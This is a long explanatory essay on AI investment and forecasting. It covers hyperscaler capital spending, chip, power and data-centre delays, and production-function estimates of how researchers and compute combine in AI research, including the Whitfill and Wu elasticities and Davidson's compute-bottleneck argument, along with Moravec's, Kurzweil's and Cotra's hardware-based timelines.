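Spending fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT's release, then grew fivefold in three years. Other totals differ because they cover different companies. They also differ because some companies count long equipment leases and others don't, as Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* explains. Fortune (2026) put 2025 spending by Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that the same four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion in the full year.

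These totals are several times the $100 billion in the 2009 question, which is worth roughly $150 billion today after inflation, but they cover much more than the AGI research that the question was about. They include ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, and even the AI spending is mostly for purposes other than AGI research. Epoch AI concluded that the leading AI developers probably don't use most of the world's AI computing power, and they need much of their own share to answer customers' questions. Nobody publishes the amount spent on research alone, so it isn't clear whether AGI research has yet received as much money as the survey described.

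Most of the new money goes to computers. In the third quarter of 2026, Google put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% into data centres, which last seven to forty years. Microsoft put about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. A company that buys mainly chips has to keep spending just to replace them.

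Companies count salaries separately from capital spending and seldom publish what they spend on AI staff. Microsoft has faced pressure to employ fewer people as its spending on machines has grown. In October 2026 it offered voluntary redundancy to 60,000 employees, about a quarter of its workforce, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*.

The extra money bought computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a little more than sixfold over two years. Vanguard's capital spending totals grew 3.2-fold from 2024 to 2026. Each dollar of capital spending therefore bought about twice as much AI computing power as in 2024, partly because chips improved and partly because companies spent a larger share of their budgets on them.

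The effect of the computing power on AI itself is harder to measure. Models improved greatly between GPT-4 and late 2026, but part of the gain came from better training methods, such as those behind reasoning models.

Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. Epoch AI put the growth at 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023. At that rate, spending would rise from $777 billion to about $2.2 trillion in 2028. The forecasts collected by Vanguard put it at $1.2 trillion in both 2028 and 2030. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, fell by 70%, to $62 billion, in the year to September 2026. The Business Times' *Meta to raise up to US$95 billion in equity* reports that Meta planned to sell up to $95 billion in new shares after its first quarter of negative free cash flow in over ten years. If spending levels off as forecast, the supply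 of new computing power will grow only as fast as chips improve for their price. A forecaster who extends the growth of recent years is assuming that investors will keep providing much larger sums each year.

### How quickly Meta and xAI caught up

Meta spent heavily to try to build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. It already had a large AI department. It spent $39.2 billion on capital projects in 2024 and planned to spend $65 billion in 2025, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. Even so, the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 disappointed many developers.

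In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal. But *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) calls a later model, Muse Wonder, Meta's first frontier model, and that came out in October 2026, sixteen months after the deal.

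Meta's case suggests that hardware was not its main problem. It had hundreds of thousands of GPUs, its own data centres and PyTorch, which its researchers had created, yet it fell behind until it hired people who had recently built better models elsewhere. Meta expected to nearly double its computing capacity in 2026, according to TVN24's *Zainwestują miliardy w rozwój AI*, but most of that could not have been ready in time to train Muse Spark. The evidence is only suggestive, because Meta was also buying chips and reorganising its research while it was hiring.

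Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with no models or data centres of its own. In February 2025, 23 months later, the company released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of the time on public tests. OpenAI had taken more than seven years to get from its founding to GPT-4. xAI had raised about $12 billion by the end of 2024, and it trained Grok 3 at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where it said it had installed 100,000 GPUs in 122 days.

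Keeping up has since become much more expensive. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, the latter to expand Colossus, according to *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report from Finance.ua. The 2027 figure is more than twenty times what xAI had raised before Grok 3.

So a rich company could catch up in about one to two years, but this doesn't mean it could reach human-level AI as quickly. Both companies were repeating work that others had already done, using published methods and experienced staff. Nobody has yet built a human-level system, so no company can hire engineers with that experience. Meta also recruited from companies doing similar work, which helped Meta but added few researchers to the field as a whole and may have slowed the projects they left.

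Amazon expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, the most of the four, but it has never had the leading language model. Much of its money pays for data centres that it rents to other companies, including Anthropic.

### Why the boom does not refute the 2009 answers

The large investments in AI came after researchers had found a method that turned computing power into ability, so the rapid progress that followed does not show that the AGI-09 participants were wrong. By 2023 researchers had the transformer, years of experience with training large models, and evidence that larger models would be better. Investors therefore knew what to fund, whereas in 2009 they would have had to choose among approaches that had not yet worked.

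A strong majority of participants expected more from designs that combined many techniques than from any single one. Goertzel and colleagues found that no specific technique had strong support from more than a few people, and the largest group favoured probability theory. Neural networks were also on the list, but a committee chosen from this group would probably have spent most of the $100 billion on other approaches.

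In 2009, a sponsor who knew how to build GPT-3 could have afforded the hardware to train it. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would have cost about $3 million at the price Cotra estimated for 2019. If the price of computing fell tenfold every four years, the same training run would have cost about $1 billion in 2009. If it fell tenfold only every ten to sixteen years, the run would have cost between $13 million and $30 million. Even the highest of these figures is 1% of the yearly budget in the survey. The sponsor would still have needed software to connect so many slow chips, but the larger obstacle was that nobody had yet designed the network.

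The next big step also cost very little. In 2012 three researchers trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games, which fits the view that progress depended on a few capable people. But they also needed ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that its creators had paid thousands of people over the internet to label. With more money, someone could have built such collections years earlier and paid more groups to test neural networks on them. Modest grants to many groups, which several participants recommended, might have brought AlexNet forward, though nobody can say by how much.

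Until researchers find a method that can produce human-level AI, extra money pays for more attempts to find one, and the gain depends on whether sponsors are willing to fund unpopular ideas. After that, money pays for scale, and the gain is much easier to predict. Whether today's spending brings human-level AI closer depends on which stage the field is in. If Byrnes is right that language models will fall short, the hundreds of billions being spent are mostly enlarging a system that can't reach the goal, and the participants' fear of misdirected funds will have come true on a scale they didn't imagine. The spending would still leave behind data centres and trained engineers that a new method could use.

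### Waiting for chips, buildings and power

A company that knows which AI chips it wants still has to wait for them. An AI processor needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory, and factories join the two in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the memory and the packaging limited AI chip production in 2025, rather than the processors themselves. Paying for more processors would therefore not have produced more finished chips.

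New chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Buyers therefore reserve supplies long in advance. Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases at the end of September 2026, and Meta had committed to about $825 billion. Each sum is several times what the company spends in a year, so much of the promised money will buy nothing usable for some time.

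Data centres are also late. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because companies that rent computing power to it had not delivered on time. It cut its yearly spending forecast by $5 billion, to $170 billion, though reports disagree about which twelve months the forecast covers. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* interprets the lower spending as a delay rather than a loss of ambition, and mentions electricity shortages and local opposition at several AI data centres. Microsoft had the money and the customers. Its cloud revenue grew 48% in a year, and the cloud business had been short of computing power for years. Its growth was limited by the time it took to get new capacity.

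*У необлачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, describes what was delaying two of the projects. Satellite pictures from 21 October showed no backup generators or cooling systems at a data centre IREN was building for Microsoft in Texas. The builder of another data centre, in New Jersey, had trouble getting permits for its generators, switched to fuel cells and then had to wait for approval of those. Regulators had already fined it $1 million for running generators without permission. Across the industry, 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 may be delayed until 2027 or later.

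Connecting a data centre to the electricity grid can take longer than building it. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while a new high-voltage line in a rich country takes four to eight. A site also needs a large transformer to use power from such a line, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at 128 weeks in the same year.

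| What a developer pays for | Typical wait | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced researchers | Weeks or months | Meta's recruits in mid-2025 |
| Computers in an existing building, with generators on site | About 4 months | xAI's Colossus |
| New data centre | 2 to 3 years | Sites that Meta will lease in Texas from 2028 and Louisiana from 2029 |
| Large transformer | About 2½ years | Average in 2025 |
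| Factory for advanced chips | 3 to 4 years | TSMC in Arizona |
| High-voltage power line | 4 to 8 years | Estimate for rich countries |

xAI built Colossus so quickly because it paid to avoid the longest waits. It moved into an empty factory and brought in gas turbines to make its own electricity. Environmental groups accused it of running some of the turbines without permits. Other developers can do the same only while there are suitable buildings and turbines to buy. If they all try at once, prices rise and they wait for turbines instead of grid connections. S&P Global (2026) put the capital cost of a data centre at $25–30 billion per gigawatt, so the $95 billion Meta hopes to raise would pay for between three and four gigawatts, but the company would still need to get the electricity to run them.

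One company can also get chips sooner by outbidding others, but the industry as a whole can't use more chips than the factories make. The leading developers have been growing faster than the supply by taking a larger share of it. If they used 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled their use each year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise to 32%, 51% and 82% in the first three years. In the fourth, they would need more than exists. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to reach this limit within a few years. After that, their growth will depend on how fast the world can produce chips. With AI capital spending already close to $1 trillion a year, Epoch thinks speeding up production enough to keep the old pace would require dramatic changes in the economy.

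Because of these waits, the value of new money depends on when human-level AI would otherwise arrive. If it would arrive in 2028, money raised in late 2026 can still pay for researchers, rented computers and perhaps some capacity in existing buildings, but a chip factory started with that money would open too late. If it would arrive in 2040, there is time to build factories and power lines as well.

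## How researchers and computing power combine to produce progress

An AI company that can't get more chips can still hire more researchers, but their work also depends on computing power. Researchers can seldom tell whether a machine learning idea will work without testing it, and every test uses computing power. If a company's computers are already busy, a hundred new researchers mostly add to the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. They can shorten the queue by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models or stopping failing runs early. If these savings are large, engineering time and hardware are separate limits on the date of human-level AI, but if they are small, engineering will seem slow because researchers are waiting for computers.

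### A formula for research

Economists use a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amount of each input, to describe how inputs combine. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote one for AI research. It starts with research effort, *F*, which combines labour, *L*, with research compute, *K*:

*F* = [*γ* × *K*^*r* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

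Here *γ* is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If *σ* is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the total. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, *F* = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).

Suppose the weights are equal and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input. It then expands to ten times as many researchers, all as good as the original ones, but keeps the same machines. If *σ* is 0.5, *r* is −1, and research effort becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. The table gives the result for other elasticities and for much larger increases in labour.

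| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 32,000 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the laboratory had ten times the researchers and ten times the machines, its research effort would rise tenfold at any elasticity of substitution between them. If it hired ten times as many people but kept the same machines, it would still gain something at any elasticity well above zero. The elasticity matters far more if AI systems supply thousands of times as much labour. With the same machines, research effort could then double or grow 300-fold, depending on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

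Progress speeds up less than proportionally as effort increases, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and can't use results their colleagues haven't obtained yet. Whitfill and Wu therefore raise effort, *F*, to a power *λ* of at most 1. If *λ* is 0.5, a 3.2-fold increase in effort speeds up progress only 1.8-fold. This effect is related to Brooks's law, but it applies even to researchers who need no training and don't need to talk to one another.

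Ideas may also become harder to find as algorithms improve. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *θ* is a constant, the complete formula is

improvement per year = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

Constant effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year if *φ* is 1, and by the same absolute amount if *φ* is 0. In the second case, each doubling of quality takes twice as long as the one before.

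*λ* and *φ* are hard to measure separately, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when progress is steady, *λ*/(1 − *φ*) equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They used earlier estimates that the efficiency of training algorithms triples each year, and that staff and computing power for experiments also roughly triple, which makes the ratio about 1. On these figures, progress was steady only because companies kept tripling what they put into research, and it would slow if they stopped. Because staff and computing power grew at similar rates, it is also hard to tell from the past which of them produced the progress.

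### How much weight computing power carries

The Cobb-Douglas function is the simplest version to test because only the weight has to be estimated. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied it to several decades of mostly American data. They estimated the country's stock of computing power from official investment figures and the price of computing, and labour from the number of people in relevant computing jobs. They measured output by papers, patents, chess ratings and scores in language modelling and image recognition. They also built an index from 8,858 combinations of machine-learning tasks and datasets.

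The weight on capital, such as computers, comes from payroll data. If firms combine inputs at the lowest cost and the elasticity of substitution is 1, each input's weight equals its share of spending. American research and development organisations paid their employees about 80% of the value they added, which leaves a weight of 0.20 for capital.

The 0.20 weight on computing power explains why papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled every two. Five doublings in a decade multiply computing power by 32, and 32 raised to the power 0.20 is 2. So ten years of growth in computing power would double output even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Douglas and Verstyuk concluded that cheaper computing was the main driver of progress, but that its effect was much weaker than the growth in computing power suggests.

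The formula closely fitted the numbers of papers and patents, though almost any two series that grow steadily for decades will appear to fit. Scores on machine-learning tests doubled about every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suspected that the difference was partly due to their assumption that AI research used a constant share of all computing power. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, so AI's share of computing power had probably grown a great deal.

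A weight of 0.20 for computing power is also too low for the leading AI companies, which spend more on machines than on researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing large models. By Douglas and Verstyuk's reasoning, the weight of computing power would then be nearer two thirds. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used two thirds and found that this weight cut the estimated return to extra research labour to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

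If the elasticity is 1 and computing power stays fixed, ten times as many researchers produce 6.3 times the effort when the weight of computing power is 0.20, but only 2.2 times when it is two thirds. A forecaster therefore needs the weight as well as the elasticity. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed an elasticity of 1, so their work doesn't provide an estimate of it.

### What four laboratories bought

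Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from what AI companies bought. A company that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more of an input when it becomes cheaper, and the size of that change reveals the elasticity. If *w* is the cost of a researcher and *p* the price of computing power, their formula implies that

ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*p*) + a constant

If computing became half as expensive relative to researchers, a company with an elasticity of 2.58 would use six times as much computing power per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would use only 1.4 times as much, so its spending on computing would fall relative to its spending on researchers.

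They collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They reported 27 observations, one per company per year, though the years they listed add up to 25. They assumed that AI systems did no research before 2025.

Their estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and computing power appeared to be good substitutes. But this calculation treats a unit of computing power as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. If researchers must test ideas on models close in size to the newest ones, they need more computing power for each test as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near frontier scale:

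*E* = *x* × research compute/training compute

If the newest model took 100 units of computing power to train and the laboratory has 300 units for research, the laboratory can run three full-size experiments. The factor *x* accounts for smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 3,000 experiments.

This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

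### Why the same data gave opposite answers

The price of computing power fell steeply relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. This suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes. If they were complements, the companies would have needed only a little more computing power per researcher as its price fell, and its share of the budget would have shrunk.

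The newest models grew faster than the price of computing fell. If computing becomes half as expensive while training runs become ten times larger, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Measured at full size, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. Companies that could easily have replaced experiments with people would have done so, but these companies spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that researchers and experiments are complements.

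Whitfill and Wu had better data for the version with plain computing power. However, if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the elasticity, and it did. They did not choose between the two versions.

The second version relies most on the weakest data, which are those on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had almost no direct information on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They took this ratio from a single report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to all four companies in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The second version fits the data almost perfectly, but the fit is weak evidence because the assumption puts training compute on both sides of the equation.

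They also had to use total headcounts, which include salespeople and managers. Many of the salaries came from job advertisements and similar sources, and they partly guessed which chips each company used. They repeated the calculation in several ways.

| Calculation | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
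| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar throughout, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which makes researchers and computing power weak complements instead of substitutes. The difference from 1 would matter little at first, because with equal weights it limits research effort to around 300 times its starting level, however much labour a company adds. The larger problem is that a different way of pricing computers can move the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.

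More than a year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model of AI research from October 2026, leaves the possible shortage of computing power for experiments to future work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Companies could more cheaply ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

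### How laboratories divide their computers

The assumption of a fixed third comes from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. Journalists who saw them reported $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute that year. Epoch AI could not establish how OpenAI had separated the two. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research compute cost $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research and development.

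Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. A run near the middle of these ranges, with 70,000 chips for 127 days at $2 an hour, would have cost about $430 million. Epoch's total for all the models was about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion.

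On this estimate, OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research and development computing as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it spent a third as much. The main reason for the difference is that "training" in OpenAI's accounts probably included many runs that never became products. If the true ratio was nine in every year, their elasticities would not change, because the constant in their equation would absorb the error. If the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, both estimates could be wrong.

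Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern as OpenAI. Both published their spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these figures with estimates of the cost of training the companies' released models.

| Company | Period | Spending on research and development computing | Share for final training runs |
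|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on the training cost of a video model, which may have been anything from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving that cost out lowers the share to about 12%. Some of the rest of the money went to unreleased models and to synthetic data, which existing models generate for training new ones, rather than to experiments. Experiments also waste more machine time than final runs, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so their share of the actual computation is smaller than their share of the money.

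Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from others which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to test the idea.

If these estimates are roughly right, a laboratory can't gain much research compute by giving up final training runs. Cancelling all of them in 2024 would have given OpenAI only about 11% more compute for other research and development. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on running its models, mostly for customers. Using all of that compute for research would have added about 40%, but OpenAI would have lost most of its income. A company that wants several times as many experiments of the same size therefore has to get more chips.

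The division has probably changed since then. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been 1% or less at the start, but nobody outside the company knows how large it is now. Researchers may increasingly have to divide computing power between experiments and the AI systems that help to write them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that the leading company will use 35% of its computing power for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and only 5–10% for running its AI researchers, but these figures are guesses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

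### Davidson's case that computing power would not bind soon

Some forecasters expect AI systems to improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. The main objection is that the AI systems would run out of computing power for experiments. Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this would probably not happen until late in the process. He published it four months before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, when the best evidence came from outside AI.

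Sceptics at Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American factories. If labour and computing power have equal weights, unlimited labour could then make research only about five times faster without more computing power. Epoch concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson read estimates from other parts of the economy as allowing maximum speeds between about 2 and 100 times today's.

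He gave several reasons not to apply such figures to AI research. The figures come from firms where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while the forecasts concern labour that grows many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of better or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. That speed-up alone would exceed the maximum implied by an elasticity of 0.7.

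Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms at first can't make good use of a sudden supply of labour, but later invent methods that suit it. Davidson thought fast AI researchers might invent such methods within days or weeks. But they may need to run experiments to find out which methods work.

Davidson also argued that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same machines. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the newest models count, and that these need no less computing power if developers use the gains to build more capable models. Davidson answered that the number of such experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years, because the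 largest training runs had grown faster than the total supply of AI computing power. Algorithmic progress had not slowed down, as it should have if these experiments were essential.

This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, unless researchers also became much better at learning from small experiments. It doesn't rule out 0.5 or 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and could have made up for part of the loss.

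Past growth in the two inputs is also evidence against a low elasticity for plain computing power. One commenter estimated that the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold since AlexNet, while research labour had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the elasticity were 0.7, labour should by now be so scarce relative to computing power that extra machines hardly help, yet companies keep buying them. This objection is much weaker against the version with frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less.

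Davidson also found the low maximum speeds implausible in themselves. He discussed with AI researchers how they could use abundant labour. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them earlier and make every part of the software more efficient. A company might also find improvements that need few experiments, and only one of these approaches has to succeed. He thought a maximum below 10 times today's speed was implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he put the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. This range is based on judgment rather than measurement, and he accepted that a sceptic could believe in a low maximum.

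His range also depends on giving researchers and computing power equal weight, which he justified by noting that companies spend a great deal on both. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, as AI companies' spending suggests, an elasticity of 0.83 limits research effort to about 8 times its starting level instead of 32. Davidson would have to raise his elasticity to about 0.9 to restore a maximum of 30 times or more.

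Davidson thought the exact elasticity within his range would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The earlier table suggests that it matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives ten times the effort, while an elasticity of 1 gives 32 times. He put the chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware at 10–40%, so the sceptics could well be right.

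### Improvements that work only at large scale

Davidson's case relies partly on small experiments, which are useful only if an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one. Small experiments can also miss improvements that are barely noticeable in a small model but matter in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency gained by replacing an older type of network with the transformer grew with the amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues report the Gundlach team's estimate that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a model's main training 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Over five years, that comes to a factor of about 98 for the largest models and 8 for small ones.

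Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that it helps equally at every scale. Ability then depends on effective compute, *A* × *T*, where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which ability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. If both are 10, ability is 100 under either formula. If researchers raise *A* to 1,000 without adding compute, ability rises to 10,000 under the usual formula but stays at 100 under the alternative, where the better algorithms help only as compute grows.

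Real algorithms lie somewhere between these formulas. The closer they are to the second, the less researchers can learn from small experiments, because a valuable idea might look worthless in a run a thousandth of full size. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing an idea at several sizes and checking whether its advantage grows, but the larger tests use most of the computing power.

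Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for Gundlach's result. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they had reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale and little reason to look for others. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find better ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories with few machines already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so progress at small scale may be faster when people work on it. However, training time isn't the measure Gundlach used.

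Both explanations fit the past, when computing power grew every year, but they lead to different forecasts if that growth slows. If improvements need scale, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as training, and extra engineers could do little about it. If researchers only chose to work at large scale, the slowdown might last just until they changed direction.

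## How forecasts weigh engineering, money and hardware

Nobody has built human-level AI, so forecasters cannot extrapolate the engineering time from past examples. They usually extend a trend they can measure, such as the price of computing or the length of the tasks AI can do, and then make an assumption about the engineering. Some assume that the engineering will be done by the time the hardware is ready. Others treat engineering as a yearly rate of improvement, as a step that may fail, or as part of a trend in what AI can do.

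### Waiting for a computer as powerful as the brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. He worked out how much computing a robot needs to detect edges and movement as well as the retina does, then scaled that up to the whole brain and got 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030. In a 1998 article he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ and expected supercomputers to reach it by about 2010 and $1,000 computers by about 2020.

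Moravec saw no need for a separate software forecast because he thought that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He blamed the field's slow progress before 1990 on computers that did only about a million instructions per second. Kurzweil did forecast software separately, expecting brain scans to provide good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029.

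Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware forecasts are now old enough to check. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of 10¹³ operations per second around 2000, and a $700 gaming card passed it in 2017, both about a decade earlier than he forecast. A card that Nvidia sold for $1,600 in 2022 came close to his higher figure of 10¹⁴. A Japanese supercomputer reached Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ in 2011, but $1,000 of hardware was still roughly a hundred times too slow in 2020.

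Hardware could remain the main limit on the date of human-level AI long after cheap computers become fast enough to run a human-level mind, because training such a mind takes far more computation than running it. If Moravec was right that running one takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, cheap computers have been fast enough for several years, and only the program to run is missing. But at that speed, GPT-3's training run would have taken about 95 years.

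### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Her model has four inputs: the amount of computation that training would need with 2020 methods, the price of computing, the most that anyone would spend on one training run, and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed.

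Cotra estimated the computation required from several "biological anchors". The smallest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations before adjustments. The largest is the computation all nervous systems have done during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The other anchors fall between these and are based on the size of the genome and on how much training a brain-sized neural network would need. She weighted the anchors and combined them into a probability distribution.

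Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years after 2025, and spending on the largest training run to double in the same time. At those rates, the amount of affordable computation grows tenfold about every four years. The largest anchor is 17 orders of magnitude above the smallest, so it would become affordable about 70 years later. The choice of anchor can therefore matter more than any assumption about chips or budgets.

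Cotra's model treats engineering mainly as better algorithms, which she expected to halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. She said she had spent very little time on this part. She also assumed that the rest of the engineering would be roughly ready when the computation became affordable. Her best guess was a 46% chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2050, and her median date for transformative AI was also 2050. She thought unfinished engineering might cause delays in the early years, but that other routes to AI could make up for them later. A forecaster who thinks developers can start the engineering only once the hardware is affordable would have to add time for it, such as Byrnes's three to six years.

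In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, although she had become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. One reason for the move was that she now thought AI could transform the world once it had automated most AI research, which might take less training. This change in the engineering goal outweighed her doubts about funding.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected basing AGI forecasts on biology in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can't estimate what a computer will need from what a brain uses. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

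In his view, the computation a task needs depends on how much its designers know. Researchers who understand intelligence well could build it on modest hardware, while those who understand little might need something like evolution's 10⁴¹ operations. He didn't think the required computation would halve smoothly every few years, because knowledge often advances through new methods. He expected whoever built AGI to use methods that nobody had thought of in 2020.

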